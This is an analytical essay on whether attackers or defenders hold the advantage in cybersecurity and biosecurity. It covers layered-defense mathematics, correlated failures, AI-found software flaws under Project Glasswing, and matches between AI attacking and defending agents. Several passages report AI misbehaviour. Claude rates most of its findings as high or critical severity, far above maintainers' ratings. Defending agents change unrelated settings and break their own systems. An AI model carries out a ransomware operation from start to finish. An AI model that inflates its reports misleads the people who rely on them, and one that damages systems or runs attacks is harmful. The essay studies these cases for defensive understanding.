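American military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps in striking a target, from finding it to assessing the damage. They call it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to intruders who had spent years trying to steal secrets from companies like their employer, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. Their kill chain has seven stages:

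1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker hides malicious code in something harmless-looking, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, because of a software flaw or because it fools a user.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts the attacker and takes instructions.
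7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, usually copying data.

An obstacle at any one stage stops the attack, so Hutchins and colleagues conclude that these attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders." They also think repeated attempts can hurt the attackers, who reuse tools and servers to save money, because every failed attempt shows defenders what to look for next time.

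An attacker with a new exploit can still fail if defenders recognize the rest of the attack. In one example, an attacker makes three attempts over seven months. Defenders block the first at delivery and find that it contained a zero-day exploit. The attacker tries the same exploit again in a new package from new servers, which gets past the defenses that worked before, but another layer stops the attack. By the third attempt, the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

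In 2011, Lockheed Martin caught an intruder late in an attack, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). A few months earlier, hackers had broken into RSA, the company behind the SecurID login system. The intruder at Lockheed Martin had valid credentials, and staff at first mistook them for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity. The case shows that a later layer can work after earlier ones fail, but companies can't report intruders they never noticed, so one success is weak evidence of how often later layers work.

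### The attacker's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that defenders need to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder leaves more signs as they take over more computers. Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, called this the attacker's dilemma. He argued that the traditional saying covers only the moment of entry, when the attacker has gained just a foothold.

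Even a very skilled attacker has trouble avoiding familiar methods at every stage. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* notes that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, used four zero-days, and that few attackers use more than one. Attackers also usually know the network less well than its owners do, so they are more likely to make mistakes.

Defenders can detect most attacks even if their chance of detection at each stage is low. Suppose they have a 20% chance of detecting an attacker at each of the seven stages, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker stays undetected throughout is 0.8^7, or 21%, so defenders catch 79% of attacks. If the chance of detection at each stage doubles to 40%, only about 3% of attacks go undetected.

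Defenders may not get seven chances to detect an attack, though. An attacker can do much of the reconnaissance by reading public web pages, and can prepare the malicious code on a private computer. If defenders can see only the last five stages and have a 20% chance of detecting the attack at each, 33% of attacks go undetected. Bejtlich acknowledged that security teams often lack visibility because other departments own the computers. In a hospital where nobody monitors the scanners and infusion pumps, the chance of detection may be close to zero for several consecutive stages.

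### Layers and paths

The two dilemmas describe different parts of the same problem. An attacker has to get past every layer on a path but can choose among many paths. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) combines them in one formula:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏<sub>paths</sub> (1 − ∏<sub>layers</sub> b)

Here b is the chance of getting past a given layer, and ∏ means "multiply together." The inner product covers all the layers on a path and gives the chance that the path works. The outer product gives the chance that every path fails, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

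If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 100 such paths lead to the same data, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

In this example, adding one layer to every path offsets a tenfold increase in paths. Lohn finds the same relationship between layers and the number of independent attacks. Ten weak layers, each of which fails 43% of the time, keep the chance of a breach to about 0.1% against five attacks, and 25 such layers are enough to do the same against a million. Defenders can therefore offset a 200,000-fold increase in attacks with 15 more layers, provided that the layers fail independently and every path has them.

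Most organizations protect some paths of attack much better than others. In an invented example from the Cloud Security Alliance, attacking a company's database directly has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, while tricking a software developer and using login details stored on the developer's personal computer has a 0.045% chance. Making the direct attack a thousand times harder would barely change the total risk. The step that uses the stored login details succeeds 90% of the time, and reducing that to 9% would cut the total risk by a factor of ten.

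Defenders can also remove paths. Suppose a company has 100 computers that can all connect to each other, which makes 4,950 possible connections. If it divides them into ten groups of ten and allows one connection between each pair of groups, only 495 remain. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that removing a network connection doesn't help if a user account still provides access to both sides, and that forgotten exceptions often restore paths a company thinks it has closed.

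The 9.5% figure also assumes that the attacker can try all 100 paths without getting caught. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1%, however many paths there are. Defenders can make searching riskier by planting decoys. If a fifth of the computers on a network are decoys that raise an alarm, an attacker who probes ten at random has about an 11% chance of avoiding them all.

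In the formula, the chance of a breach depends on the number of paths and on the number and strength of the layers. With the same 100 paths, adding a fourth layer lowers that chance from 9.5% to 1%. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish the Cloud Security Alliance's conclusion that the mathematics currently favors attackers. The Alliance says that its figures are illustrative and that most of these quantities probably can't be measured, so the formula is better for comparing defenses than for deciding which side is ahead.

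### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. One stolen administrator password may let an attacker switch off the firewall, the virus scanner and the alarms. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or trick defeats several layers at once.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single weakness defeats all three layers on a path. The attacker's chance of getting through that path rises from 0.1% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. The table shows the effect of adding more layers when the attacker otherwise has a 10% chance of getting past each one. In the last column, the same weakness affects all 100 paths.

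| Layers on each path | One path, independent layers | One path, 5% chance of a shared weakness | 100 paths, independent layers | 100 paths, 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 63% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

If all the layers share a weakness that an attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting, adding more of them can't push the risk below 5%. Once the risk reaches that level, the defender gains more from fixing the weakness or adding a different kind of layer. If there were instead 100 attack paths, each with a separate 5% chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work.

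Security products do seem to fail together. If two products each let through one attack in 100 and failed independently, the pair would let through one in 10,000. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* reports that the testing company NSS Labs found that multiplying failure rates this way greatly overestimates the protection, because attacks that get past one product tend to get past others too. In a separate demonstration, the security researcher Rahul Kashyap used a single modified exploit to get past seven layers of protection on a computer, all of which depended on the integrity of the operating system's kernel.

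The best-known experiment on independence was about accidental mistakes in software. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them all and accepting the majority answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

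In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. After passing 200 test cases, each program was run on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

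*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Several forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, so different campuses and teachers did not prevent shared mistakes.

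Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that redundancy may help less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless.

AI programmers show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial test. Two or more of these failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

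Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a group of three failed on 131, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, voting would have reduced the average to less than one.

Both experiments used random cases, whereas an attacker can choose the input. An attacker who finds a shared fault that appears in 131 of a million random cases may be able to trigger it every time. Redundancy that works well against accidents may therefore protect much less against attacks.

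The same difference limits the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed to explain accidents such as medical errors. Each barrier is a slice with holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in Reason's model open and close at random. An attacker, however, can search for holes that line up or wait until they do.

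Reason also distinguished mistakes by frontline staff from what he called latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed designs, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. Latent failures are a likely source of common causes. For example, a company's decision to halve its security team may open three seemingly separate holes: an outdated firewall, unread alerts and untested backups.

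Simplifying a defense can create common causes of failure too. In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, Zeltser recommends choke points, such as a single sign-on system that controls access to all of a company's online services. Zeltser compares this to the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where the English forced a larger French army into a narrow field between woods. A single sign-on system replaces many badly guarded entrances with one that defenders can guard well. But an attacker who defeats it gets past that layer for every service at once.

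It is also very hard to prove that layers are independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two layers together are supposed to fail once in a billion attempts, testers would need about a billion attempts to expect one failure. Any very small breach probability that comes from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, including the one in a billion for the company's database, should be treated as a guess.

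### Detection in time

A defender who detects an attack still has to stop it. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) separates two strategies that the attacker's dilemma tends to combine. A blockade needs at least one layer to hold, while in a delay strategy every layer may eventually fail, but together they slow the attacker enough for defenders to find and remove them.

In Lohn's simplest delay model, attackers break layers at a steady rate while defenders look for broken layers and repair them. The more layers are broken, the more often defenders find one, so the number of broken layers eventually stops rising. The defender needs more layers than this maximum, which is

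time to discover and repair a broken layer / time to find and break a layer

If defenders take ten days and the attacker takes two, the number of broken layers levels off at five, so six layers are enough. Defenders can therefore be slower than attackers and still win. The model assumes that every broken layer gives defenders a continuing chance to notice the intruder, which Lohn acknowledges is not true of all defenses.

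Some weaknesses leave no time for a response because they expose data directly. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the private information of a website's other users. Websites had to let users reach their own information and often kept everyone's on the same servers, so attackers had few other layers to get past. Even defenders who noticed the attack at once could not recover what it had already exposed.

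Magonia treats immediate theft as an exception and notes that stolen passwords are often the start of a longer attack. That is reasonable when the attacker wants control of a whole network. But for a company whose most valuable asset is its customers' records, immediate theft may matter more than any other attack.

### Attacks at machine speed

A long kill chain used to protect defenders because automated attackers made too many mistakes to finish it. An attacker that completes each step 90% of the time finishes a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder,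 a later version succeeded in six of ten, which implies that it completed each step about 98% of the time. More capable models have since replaced that version, so the number of steps alone no longer offers much protection.

But the simulation lacked three things the attacker's dilemma depends on: active defenders, defensive tools, and a penalty for setting off alerts. If defenders had even a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%.

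Whether defenders can react in time depends mainly on how their speed compares with the attacker's. Suppose AI cuts the attacker's time per layer in the earlier example from two days to two hours. If defenders still take ten days to react, they need more than 120 layers. If they cut their own time to ten hours, six layers are enough again.

Lohn's 2025 model, which treats detection as random, gives a similar result. Speeding up both sides equally only gives the attacker more attempts, which extra layers can offset. When detecting an intruder takes as long on average as breaking a layer, about seven extra layers offset a thousandfold increase in attacks. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, a defender with 20 layers needs 40 to keep each attack's chance of success the same.

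AI could also weaken layered defenses by learning from failed attempts. Suppose each of three layers has a 5% chance of failing on a given attempt. An attacker who has to get past all three in the same attempt needs 8,000 attempts on average. An attacker who remembers how to beat each layer can defeat them one at a time, in about 60 attempts. Each layer then adds about 20 attempts instead of multiplying the total by 20, though every attempt still gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker.

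Lohn calculates that those chances can be enough. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is under 5%. Doubling the number of layers makes a breach extremely unlikely. But if there are only 15 layers and the chance of detection per attempt falls to 2.5%, at least one breach becomes practically certain. Lohn assumes that defenders remove each attacker as soon as they detect it and repair everything it broke.

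Removing an attack path works as well against a fast attacker as against a slow one, and so does a layer that automatically blocks suspicious activity. But an alert that no one reads until Monday is useless against an attack that finishes on Saturday night. Adding more alerts of this kind creates more chances to detect the attack, but not to stop it.

Defenders can also slow attackers down. Lohn suggests locking accounts after repeated wrong passwords and requiring a person to approve large file transfers or mass deletions. AI can't do much to speed up some other steps in an attack, since copying data takes as long as the network connection requires, and a deceptive email does nothing until someone opens it. But deliberate delays also slow down legitimate work. A bank may accept an hour's wait before a large transfer of customer records, while an emergency department can't wait that long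 for a patient's scan.

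## What do measurements in cybersecurity show?

Few researchers have tried to estimate what a single cyberattack cost both the attacker and the defender. Slayton did so for Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) summarizes the finding that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, a cost ratio of roughly 10 in favor of defense.

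The attackers who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges spent most of their money on intelligence. To damage a centrifuge without anyone noticing, they had to know the pressures and settings its engineers used, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) reports that getting this knowledge took spies on the ground, and that the attack delayed Iran's program by less than three months. Stealing data costs far less. Slayton attributes most successful break-ins to the attackers' simpler goals and the defenders' poor management, so she ties the offense-defense balance to particular organizations and their aims.

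She also counts the attack's benefits. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay is worth up to $2.5 billion, so even an attack costing $300 million could have been worth the money.

*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports the opposite result for the same attack, with $7 spent on defense for every dollar of offense, a cost ratio of about 0.14. Malone's other case shows how such a gap can arise. In 2007, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic from hijacked computers, which Malone estimates would have cost $72,000 to rent. He compares this with $30.5 million of defense, or $424 for each dollar of attack. But the $30.5 million is an estimate of what the government, two banks and three news companies spent on all computer security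 in a year. The attack lasted about four weeks, and counting only one month of that spending would lower the figure to $35. Most of the remaining $35 comes from applying American spending percentages to Estonia.

Stuxnet is also a likely outlier, according to Valeriano (2017) in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with fairly cheap protection. Valeriano suggests collecting data from public breaches and war games instead. Slayton doubted that this would work, because many victims keep quiet and successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of an attack's cost. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. Nobody had counted, because recording each attempt would have distracted the attackers. This is less of an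 obstacle with AI agents, because software can log every command they try.

### Nine arguments on each side

Lohn's 2025 review took a different approach and collected the reasons people give for thinking that one side has the advantage.

| For defense | For offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the network that attackers must cross | One success is enough |
| Defenders can recover from damage | Attackers choose whom to strike |
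| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can supply their own resources on the spot | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenses have to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks escalation | Many defenders share the same weaknesses |
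| Attackers lack legitimacy | Failures can spread between connected systems |

Nobody knows how much weight each argument deserves, so having nine on each side doesn't show that offense and defense are balanced. Lohn asks how AI at several levels of ability would change each argument, along with 48 further claims about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis had assembled. Lohn lists 44 likely effects, some favoring offense and others favoring defense.

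He also doubts that a single balance is worth defining, because the phrase can refer to money, damage, influence over other states, or the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. If a bank doubles its security budget and its losses fall by half, the balance has moved toward offense when measured by money spent but toward defense when measured by damage. Money is also very hard to measure, and published estimates of what attacks cost differ by a factor of a million.

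CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, because defenders can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. This holds only if AI does defenders' work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Researchers can measure, at least in part, whether defenders are keeping up.

### What the usual indicators capture

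Of these indicators, the cost of finding and fixing a flaw is the closest to Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, measured it in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them.

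These figures leave out the time people spend checking each report. Suppose an AI system produces reports for $150 each, a volunteer spends $200 worth of time checking each one, and one report in five is right. Each real flaw then costs $1,750 to find and confirm, including $1,000 of volunteers' time, which cheaper searching would hardly reduce.

Another common indicator is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation. The security company Mandiant put the average at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. *Security after signatures* (Jones, 2026) observes that the time can be negative, because attackers often start before a flaw has an entry in the public catalog. This is a good measure of how fast defenders have to be, but it covers only the flaws that attackers exploit. If attackers exploited 20 flaws after an average of 30 days in one year, and ten flaws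 after an average of five days in the next, the average would get much worse even though the number of exploited flaws had halved.

Time to repair is most useful when compared with time to exploitation. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organizations had fully repaired only 54% of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and that the median repair took 32 days. If an attacker needs five days to exploit a flaw, the median repair leaves it exposed for almost four weeks. This is only a rough comparison because the two figures come from different sets of flaws, but it fits Lohn and Jackson's finding that installing patches is often the slow step.

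In Mandiant's investigations, the median time that intruders went undetected fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Some of this drop came from attackers revealing themselves, as criminals do when they lock a company's files and demand a ransom. When victims learned of a break-in this way, the median in 2024 was five days. More ransomware and less spying would therefore lower the overall median even if defenders had not become better at detecting intruders. The median also excludes intruders who have never been found.

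Losses come closest to what the public cares about. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a third more than the year before. This total is not a good measure of how easy computers are to attack. Most of it was fraud, which often involves no break-in, and it also depends on how many victims report their losses and how much of the economy has moved online.

All of these figures predate the models of 2026, so they serve better as a baseline than as a description of the present.

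### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note that those 14 are almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla repaired in all of 2025.

In April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited access to it. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing let about 50 organizations use the model to search their own software for flaws. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how many of these the partners have repaired, because companies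 such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without disclosing it.

Outsiders can follow the open-source part, in which Anthropic reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain free software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals recorded in May, and *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
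|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a released repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled from about 1,500 flaws to about 4,460, even though the share doubled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported roughly 150 flaws a week and maintainers repaired roughly 23 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are duplicates or mistakes and some arrived only weeks before the count.

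The security company VulnCheck is much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 repairs with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, and calls that "a staggering failure." Both numbers come from Anthropic, but neither is the best one for calculating a repair rate. KIberblick points out that the 217 are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include repairs that maintainers released without replying. The 37,966 appear to be what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone assessed it. They would therefore include findings that maintainers were never told about and so couldn't repair.

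Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are real, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, about a sixth of the total. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix. Anthropic considers the number of repairs a more reliable measure, though a slow one. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and he found "something fishy" in the data (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

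The experience of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, shows that checking reported flaws takes work. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of five flaws that Anthropic's model had described as confirmed. After hours of checking, only one remained, and it was minor. Of 34 later reports that VulnCheck tallied, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. New flaws are probably unusually hard to find in curl, since people had already searched it thoroughly. But severity ratings seem inflated more widely. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

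Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck, and says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In October it began offering maintainers a scanner that gave them unchecked results immediately, and nearly 5,000 reports went out that way. This gets information to defenders sooner, but leaves the checking to maintainers, who have less time for it than Anthropic does. KIberblick runs a small search service that verifies every finding first, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. That comparison isn't controlled, and the service has an interest in making it, but it is consistent with what happened at curl. Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

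VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and suggests that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. Some of the rise may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in batches. If the rise is mostly real, it supports the view that AI searches increasingly find the same flaws, and some of the other searchers may be attackers.

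### A flaw with nobody to update

Finding a weakness helps defenders most before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

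The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's report "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260". Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed patching. If the same attack had been discovered ten years after adoption, every bank and browser using HAWK would have had to replace it, and an attacker who found the attack first could have forged signatures in the meantime.

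### AI attackers against AI defenders

Counts of flaws reveal little about what happens when attackers and defenders work on the same machine at the same time. Balassone and colleagues tried to measure this directly by running 23 matches between teams of AI agents. The two teams had identical machines, but the defending agents had full administrator access to their own, while the attacking agents had only the address of the other team's machine.

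| Result | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services running throughout | 11 | 24% |
| Did both and let nobody in | 7 | 15% |

The gap between 54% and 28% is statistically significant, and the researchers interpret it as a defensive advantage. That advantage disappears when defenders must also keep services running. The researchers see the results under stricter criteria as near parity and as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers.

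The data are too thin for that. Under the strictest standard, the 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead runs from −4 to +30 percentage points, so the matches are compatible with anything from a slight defensive advantage to a very large offensive one. The first comparison is also uneven, because a defender with administrator access who closes one hole out of three counts as a success, even if the attacker gets in through another. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software they tested.

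Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The winner captured one of the files that proved a successful attack in only three of the remaining 11, and the other eight were decided by whose services stayed up. The defending agents' main problem in these matches was damage they did to their own systems. They often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when something stopped working.

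### Why repair falls behind

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that AI agents get clearer feedback when attacking than when defending. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes his argument in detail. An attacking agent can tell whether its exploit worked, and automated tools do well with such clear signals. A defending agent often has no such signal, because a quiet night may mean that the defenses held, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed an attack.

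Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacking agent that fails 99 times in 100 still gets ten break-ins out of 1,000 tries, while a defending agent with only a 1% failure rate breaks something ten times in every 1,000 changes to the live systems it is supposed to protect. A bad firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an intruder can. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which gives up much of AI's speed.

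This is convincing for a hospital's network but less so for the software the hospital buys. A developer can test a repair on a copy that no patient depends on, by rerunning the exploit and the program's other tests. Such tests allowed the AI Cyber Challenge to score repairs automatically. So AI may well speed up writing repairs long before anyone trusts it to install them. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing reports for human analysts, and judging the rest by how far a mistake would reach and whether anyone could reverse it. His agency is also pursuing a more ambitious use, a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. It has also written with Britain's AI Security Institute about using AI to harden systems (AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*).

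Many organizations are slow to install security updates, even safe ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls them trailing-edge organizations, which have old software, few security staff and, so far, little reason to change. The paper cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some firms without an update policy surely get automatic updates anyway, so the 32% figure probably overstates the problem.

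Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been a reasonable bet. Vulnerable companies have far outnumbered skilled attackers, so attackers have picked the most profitable targets. Suppose a small manufacturer would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 5% chance of working. The attack is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, attackers would lose money on it, so the manufacturer is safe with almost no defenses. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same company becomes a good target even though its computers are no more vulnerable than before.

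Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to develop exploits, so firms that lag behind today's best practice would need to do more than catch up with it. In the scaling models, investment by both sides eventually helps the defender, but this is little reassurance for these firms because the models assume that the defender invests. Murphy and Stone predict that many firms will invest only after an attack, as companies have tended to in the past. Even then, firms may spend too little because customers whose data leaks bear much of the harm.

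### Record patching without a wave of attacks

If AI favors attackers this much, attacks should be rising. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months, and software makers then issued patches at record rates. But Martin reports that by late September, nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

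The limited evidence since then suggests the same. By November 9, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalog to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. However, defenders found these flaws first, and many became public only once a fix existed. The catalog would not include a flaw that a criminal group finds with its own AI and keeps secret.

Attackers may not need new flaws. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe JadePuffer, which in July became the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model carried out from start to finish. They judge that AI favors attackers in the short term, but find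 that criminals and states have mostly used it to speed up familiar methods. A count of exploited flaws could miss an increase in such attacks, which would show up in stolen accounts and ransom payments.

The calm is evidence against the more alarming forecasts, some of which gave a timescale of months. It is weaker evidence that defenders are winning, because releasing a record number of patches also creates risk. Every patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and it protects only those who install it. If developers release ten patches a week and a company takes five weeks to install each one, it has about 50 known flaws open at any time. At 30 patches a week, with the same delay, it has about 150. The first sign that attackers had caught up would probably be more break-ins through flaws that already had patches.

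## What can be measured in biosecurity?

Biological attacks are too rare to count usefully, whereas researchers can count software flaws by the thousand and repeat a simulated break-in as often as they like. There has been one fatal biological attack in about 40 years. At that rate, the chance of a decade without one is 78%, and if AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 61%. A decade without a fatal attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the risk had risen.

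Biology also differs because a contagious agent multiplies after an attack, so the harm can far exceed what the amount released could cause without spreading. Defense is slow and physical, too. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone.

Researchers also cannot run the decisive experiment, a direct test of whether AI helps people make weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that such a study could violate national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results carry over to weapons work.

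### The claim that offense has the advantage

Bengio and colleagues cited a single study for their claim that offense may currently have the advantage in biology. Casey Aveggio and three colleagues published that study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, at RAND in 2025. They used a qualitative method, identifying five broad differences between attackers and defenders and judging which side each one favors. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes these differences.

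| Difference | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Offense | A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. |
| Cost | Offense | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. |
| Number of threats | Offense | Attackers need only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant. Defenders must prepare for all of them. |
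| Tolerance for failure | Offense | Attackers can try again, but one failure by defenders could be catastrophic. |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defense | Governments and companies have more money and equipment than people working in secret. |

The list is a reasonable guide to what someone would have to measure. Its score of four to one doesn't measure the balance, just as Lohn's nine arguments on each side of cybersecurity didn't show that offense and defense were tied.

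Much work remains before the costs of attack and defense can be compared. The attacker's cost should be the average cost of a successful attack, which depends on a success rate that nobody knows. Suppose an attempt costs $300,000 and defenders spend $3 billion. If every attempt succeeds, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 0.0001, which would be an enormous advantage for offense. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a success costs $300 million on average and the ratio rises to 0.1, which still favors offense, but by a thousand times less. The $3 billion also buys protection against natural epidemics, so not all of it should count as the cost of defending against attack.

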